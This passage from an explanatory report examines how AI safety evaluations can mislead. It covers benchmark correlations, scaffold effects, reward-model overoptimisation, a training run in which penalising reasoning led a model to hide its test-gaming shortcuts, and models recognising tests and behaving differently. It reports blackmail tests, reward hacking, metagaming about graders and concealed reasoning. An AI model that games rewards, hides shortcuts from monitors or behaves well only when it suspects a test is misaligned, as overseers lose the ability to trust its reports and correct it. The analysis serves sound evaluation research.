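Wang and colleagues did adjust for the average score on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They then compared the benchmarks with three further tests they ran on the same models. The strongest result was a partial correlation of 0.72, across 19 models, between AgentHarm and a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The 95% interval from resampling developers ran from 0.17 to 0.97, and would include zero under some assumptions about two models whose AgentHarm runs failed. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so this is another case of similar behaviours predicting each other.

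Scores on the safety benchmarks had no clear relationship with behaviour in a test where models could blackmail someone or leak documents in a fictional company. After adjustment, the correlations were 0.37 for R-Judge, 0.28 for InjecAgent and 0.13 for AgentHarm, none statistically significant. The R-Judge correlation also depends on the scoring. On the 18 models with all three scores, it was 0.41 when Wang and colleagues counted the harmless records a model recognised correctly, and −0.46 when they counted the dangerous ones.

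Capability didn't reliably predict behaviour on the blackmail test. Among the original 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. In an expanded set of 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, and its interval included zero. So an adjustment for capability that is right for one group of models may be wrong for another. The adjustment also removes only the effects of capabilities that the chosen tests measure, and MMLU and GPQA don't measure planning or tool use.

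An analyst who only wants a good prediction doesn't need to remove the effect of capability, which is often already known and may be a useful signal. They can use a partial correlation to check whether a safety score improves on a prediction from capability alone. But a prediction that relies mainly on capability could fail for a highly capable model with poor safety training, a case developers particularly need to detect.

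### The same model in a different system

All these scores describe a model under test conditions, but people use it inside a product with its own instructions, tools and checks. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it (the scaffold), and C is the context, including the users and any human oversight. They imagine two hospitals using the same model. One passes questions straight to it. The other has it ask about medical history, current drugs and allergies before it recommends anything. The model's benchmark scores are the same for both hospitals, so they can't reveal which system gives safer advice. In the terms used earlier, B is not identifiable from M alone unless S and C are fixed or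 make no difference.

This argument is valid, but it doesn't establish how much S and C matter in practice. To find out, Vishwarupe and colleagues put 15 medical, legal and technical questions to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Twelve of the questions left out important details. Each model answered every question under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts in total. Two raters who didn't know which instructions had been used scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on three qualities. The table shows the average scores on the 12 incomplete questions for one of these qualities, whether the reply helped the user check the answer.

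| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan first | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Give confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last set of instructions raised Claude's score to the maximum, left GPT-4o's unchanged and seems to have lowered Llama's, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Llama scored highest of the three models without instructions, so a developer who tested them only that way would have chosen it for a product that uses the last set, even though Claude scored highest with those instructions.

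The test is limited evidence for the general argument. It used 12 transcripts per cell, three models and one kind of scaffold, a block of instructions. The instructions that changed Claude's score were direct requests for the quality being rated, so the result mainly shows that Claude followed them. GPT-4o's result is odd, because the paper also includes a sample conversation in which GPT-4o follows the same kind of instructions well. The scores measure how helpfully a model clarifies and explains, not whether it deceives or harms anyone.

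Gringras's experiment is a much larger test of the same claim, with 60,112 scored answers. Six models took four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds, one that alternates reasoning with actions and one with several cooperating agents, changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits each question into parts and combines the answers, lowered the average by 7.3 points. This was mainly because it dropped the multiple-choice options when it passed on the parts, so the models were in effect answering a different question.

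The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. That small share doesn't mean the effect was negligible, because a 7-point drop in one of four set-ups produces roughly the same figure when each answer is scored only as safe or unsafe. Averaging also hid large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, the question-splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

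So the scaffold often matters less than one might expect from Vishwarupe and colleagues' argument, but it can occasionally matter a lot. A developer who measured only the bare models and applied the average effect of the question-splitting scaffold would have expected both Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 to lose about 7 points, and would have been wrong about Llama 4 by 26 points. OpenAI's failed forecast for calculator hacking fits this pattern, since the likely cause was a mismatch between the test software and ChatGPT's. However, Gringras tested mostly short questions, and a scaffold could have larger effects on an agent that works for hours with real tools.

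## How training and testing change the link between signal and behaviour

New users, tools and instructions can break the link between a signal and the behaviour it stands for. Developers can also break it by picking outputs with a good signal, or by training a model to produce one. During testing, a model may recognise the test and behave differently.

### Choosing cases by their signal

Suppose a grader's score and a reply's true quality correlate at 0.6, and both follow bell curves. A company generates many replies and picks one whose score is 3 standard deviations above average. Its expected quality is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 standard deviations above average, because a score that high usually comes partly from quality and partly from luck. Only about 7% of replies with this score are 3 or more standard deviations above average in quality.

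Selection by score alone is a form of covariate shift. High scores become more common, but a reply with a given score is as good as before. A predictor fitted to the reference data would therefore predict a quality of 1.8, and the analyst would go wrong only by treating the score itself as the quality. But only one or two in 1,000 random replies score this high, so the reference data contain little evidence that the usual pattern holds at such scores.

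If higher scores stop indicating higher quality at the top of the range, choosing the highest-scoring reply can make results worse. The following example adapts one from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A chatbot gives a good reply 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a flashy but bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The grader's score is 60% quality and 40% flashiness, and only the bad reply is flashy, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Because the flashy reply is rare, score and quality still correlate at 0.82. The table shows the results when the company generates several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one.

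| Replies generated | Average score of the chosen reply | Average quality of the chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With five replies, the company is usually choosing between good and mediocre ones, and the score helps it choose. With 100 replies, there is an 87% chance that at least one is flashy, and the company always picks a flashy reply when there is one.

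### Training against the signal

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure to the model itself by making high-scoring replies more likely. The scores often come from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before quality falls. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the score that the larger reward model gave its replies. They called this the gold score and treated it as the true measure of quality.

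The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's replies have moved from those of the original model. For choosing the best of n replies, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

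R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets the initial gain and β the later decline. With made-up values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the first formula peaks at a gold score of 0.8 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 replies. With 60,000 replies, d is 3.16 and the gold score falls to 0.53. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using at most 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted their results for 60,000.

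Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths, so the proxy gives longer answers higher scores even where the extra words no longer help. Regression towards the mean can't explain the fall, because if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise both followed bell curves, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training labels also helped.

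Collecting fresh labels during training should delay the fall. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new proxy before each, the value given by the second formula rises by βd ln k. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. The calculation implies diminishing returns, since going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight.

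Later studies have found similar curves with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how many labels a given amount of optimisation needs. With M labelled comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

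√(min{ln M, K})

Once K exceeds ln M, the labels contain too little information to guide further optimisation. Because of the logarithm, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only about 25%.

Developers now often use a language model to grade replies against a rubric (a list of criteria), and this signal can fail in the same way. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader, also scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The scores it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's scores for the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

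The gap between the two graders' scores grew from 29 points to as much as 44, so a constant bias in the weaker grader can't explain the pattern. A developer who measured the gap early and subtracted 29 points from the final 72% would estimate a score of 43%, while the stronger grader gave about 28%. The stronger grader makes mistakes too, but Yang and colleagues also found that the trained model's answers had become more like templates. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the fall on science questions to 16.4 points.

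Quality can fall without rising first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while its reward rose. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that how quality changes depends on how the signal's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. If a grader adds the same number of points to every reply, the ranking is still correct, so choosing the highest score does no harm.

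Even a reward for honesty can have this effect. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), Anthropic found in February 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was adding more and more caveats during training because a reward meant to encourage honesty favoured them. The company returned to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environment. Caveats may be a reasonable sign of honesty in a model that was never rewarded for them, but a model's learning to add them for reward makes them a much weaker sign.

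### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers also monitor models by reading their written reasoning, which may openly discuss a shortcut, such as gaming the tests that grade a task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

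During the run, wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An observer relying on the model's reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half and that the penalty was working. Counting the shortcuts the model mentioned would also have been misleading. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start. The 26% rise would bring that to 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, an apparent fall of 10%.

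The confusion-matrix correction wouldn't have fixed this, because training had caused concept shift, meaning that a shortcut no longer produced the same signal as before. At the start, the reasoning revealed 88.8% of shortcuts. An analyst using that sensitivity would have estimated 80 / 0.888 = 90 shortcuts at the end, 36 too few. The analyst would have needed fresh labels based on the solutions themselves.

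In a comparable run without the reasoning visible, shortcut-related wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This evidence comes from one small run, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in another. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. This also matters for forecasts, because Williams and colleagues rely on readable reasoning to detect deceptive behaviour and warn that future models may reason less legibly.

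Keeping a signal out of training doesn't protect it completely, because developers can still use it to choose between models. If a developer compares 20 training runs on a held-out honesty test and keeps the best, that run's score will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average. If test scores and honesty have a correlation of 0.6, the model's expected honesty is only about 1.1 standard deviations above average. This is an ordinary selection effect, and the developer can allow for it or run a fresh test on the chosen model.

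### Recognising a test

A model might also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues measured several forms of this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade its work. The table includes simulated deployment, in which GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to real users' old messages.

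| Source of transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

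In each of the six groups of standard tests in the study, the detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It seems to have relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures show that a model can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it makes this distinction unprompted while working, or that it acts differently as a result. An AIME question obviously comes from a test, but a model that can recognise this may still solve it in the usual way.

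For inference, the important quantity is the difference in behaviour. If a is the share of cases that a model treats as tests, the rate of misbehaviour is

rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of cases when it suspects a test and in 2% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of test cases and 5% of real ones, it will misbehave in about 0.6% of test cases and 1.9% of real ones. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the test gives the right rate, however obvious the test is. If the model recognises every test case, the results can't show whether suspicion changes its behaviour, because they contain no information about what it does when it suspects nothing.

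Simulated deployment largely avoids the problem. If the detector's 5.12% and 5.38% reflect what the model suspects, the model is about equally suspicious in both settings, so the simulated rate will be almost right even if suspicion has a large effect. But GPT-5.2 was replying to messages from its own users. A different model could notice something odd about old conversations or simulated tools that GPT-5.2 missed.

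### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Comparing transcripts that mention testing with those that don't is a poor way to measure how test awareness affects behaviour. An outrageous request may look more like a test and also be easier to refuse, so awareness and refusal would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Williams and colleagues report that awareness more often seemed to influence the model's decisions in alignment tests than in simulated deployment, but this finding rests on a judgement about the model's reasoning. Showing an effect requires an experiment that changes awareness while keeping the request the same.

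Telling a model whether it is being tested can change behaviour that depends on its awareness of testing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) demonstrates this in a model built to produce a particular marker when it detects a test. The marker became more frequent when researchers told the model it was in an evaluation, and nearly disappeared when they told it that it wasn't. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Because the researchers built this dependence into the model, the result doesn't show how much ordinary models' behaviour depends on awareness of testing.

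Researchers can also change the model's activations directly, which they call steering. Earlier experiments found that steering changes both how often models mention tests and how safely they behave. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives two possible explanations for these results. Steering may change awareness, which then changes behaviour, or the steering direction may overlap with the model's representation of refusal and affect refusal directly. The paper therefore intervenes on a small set of neurons linked to mentions of testing. Intervening on these neurons suppresses the mentions across several benchmarks and models, while intervening on random neurons has little effect.

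The direction of the effect also varies. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that steering improved safety in contexts that looked like deployment but reduced it in those that looked like tests. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) studied 55 safety prompts that made Qwen3-32B especially likely to suspect a test. It distinguished suspecting a test of capabilities from suspecting a test of safety, and found that the first predicted compliance with the request. A model that suspects a capabilities test may therefore look less safe in testing than it is in use, so developers can't assume that every test result is too favourable.

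According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon shows much more evaluation awareness than earlier Gemini models, but the evidence is mixed on whether this affects its results. In one passage of reasoning, Argon rejects hijacking a compiler because this would make it a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. That reason would carry less weight when the model didn't expect researchers to be watching.

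*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends writing each safety prompt in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and checking that both ask for the same thing. A difference in behaviour then shows how much the appearance of a test matters. If there is no difference, the developer has to check that the model didn't recognise both versions as tests.

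Counting mentions of testing is a weak check on this. The same paper found that, in almost all the open models it studied, the activations contained more information about tests than the answers revealed. If a new model mentions testing less often than the old one, the tests may have become more realistic, or training may have changed what the model writes down, as in Google's run.
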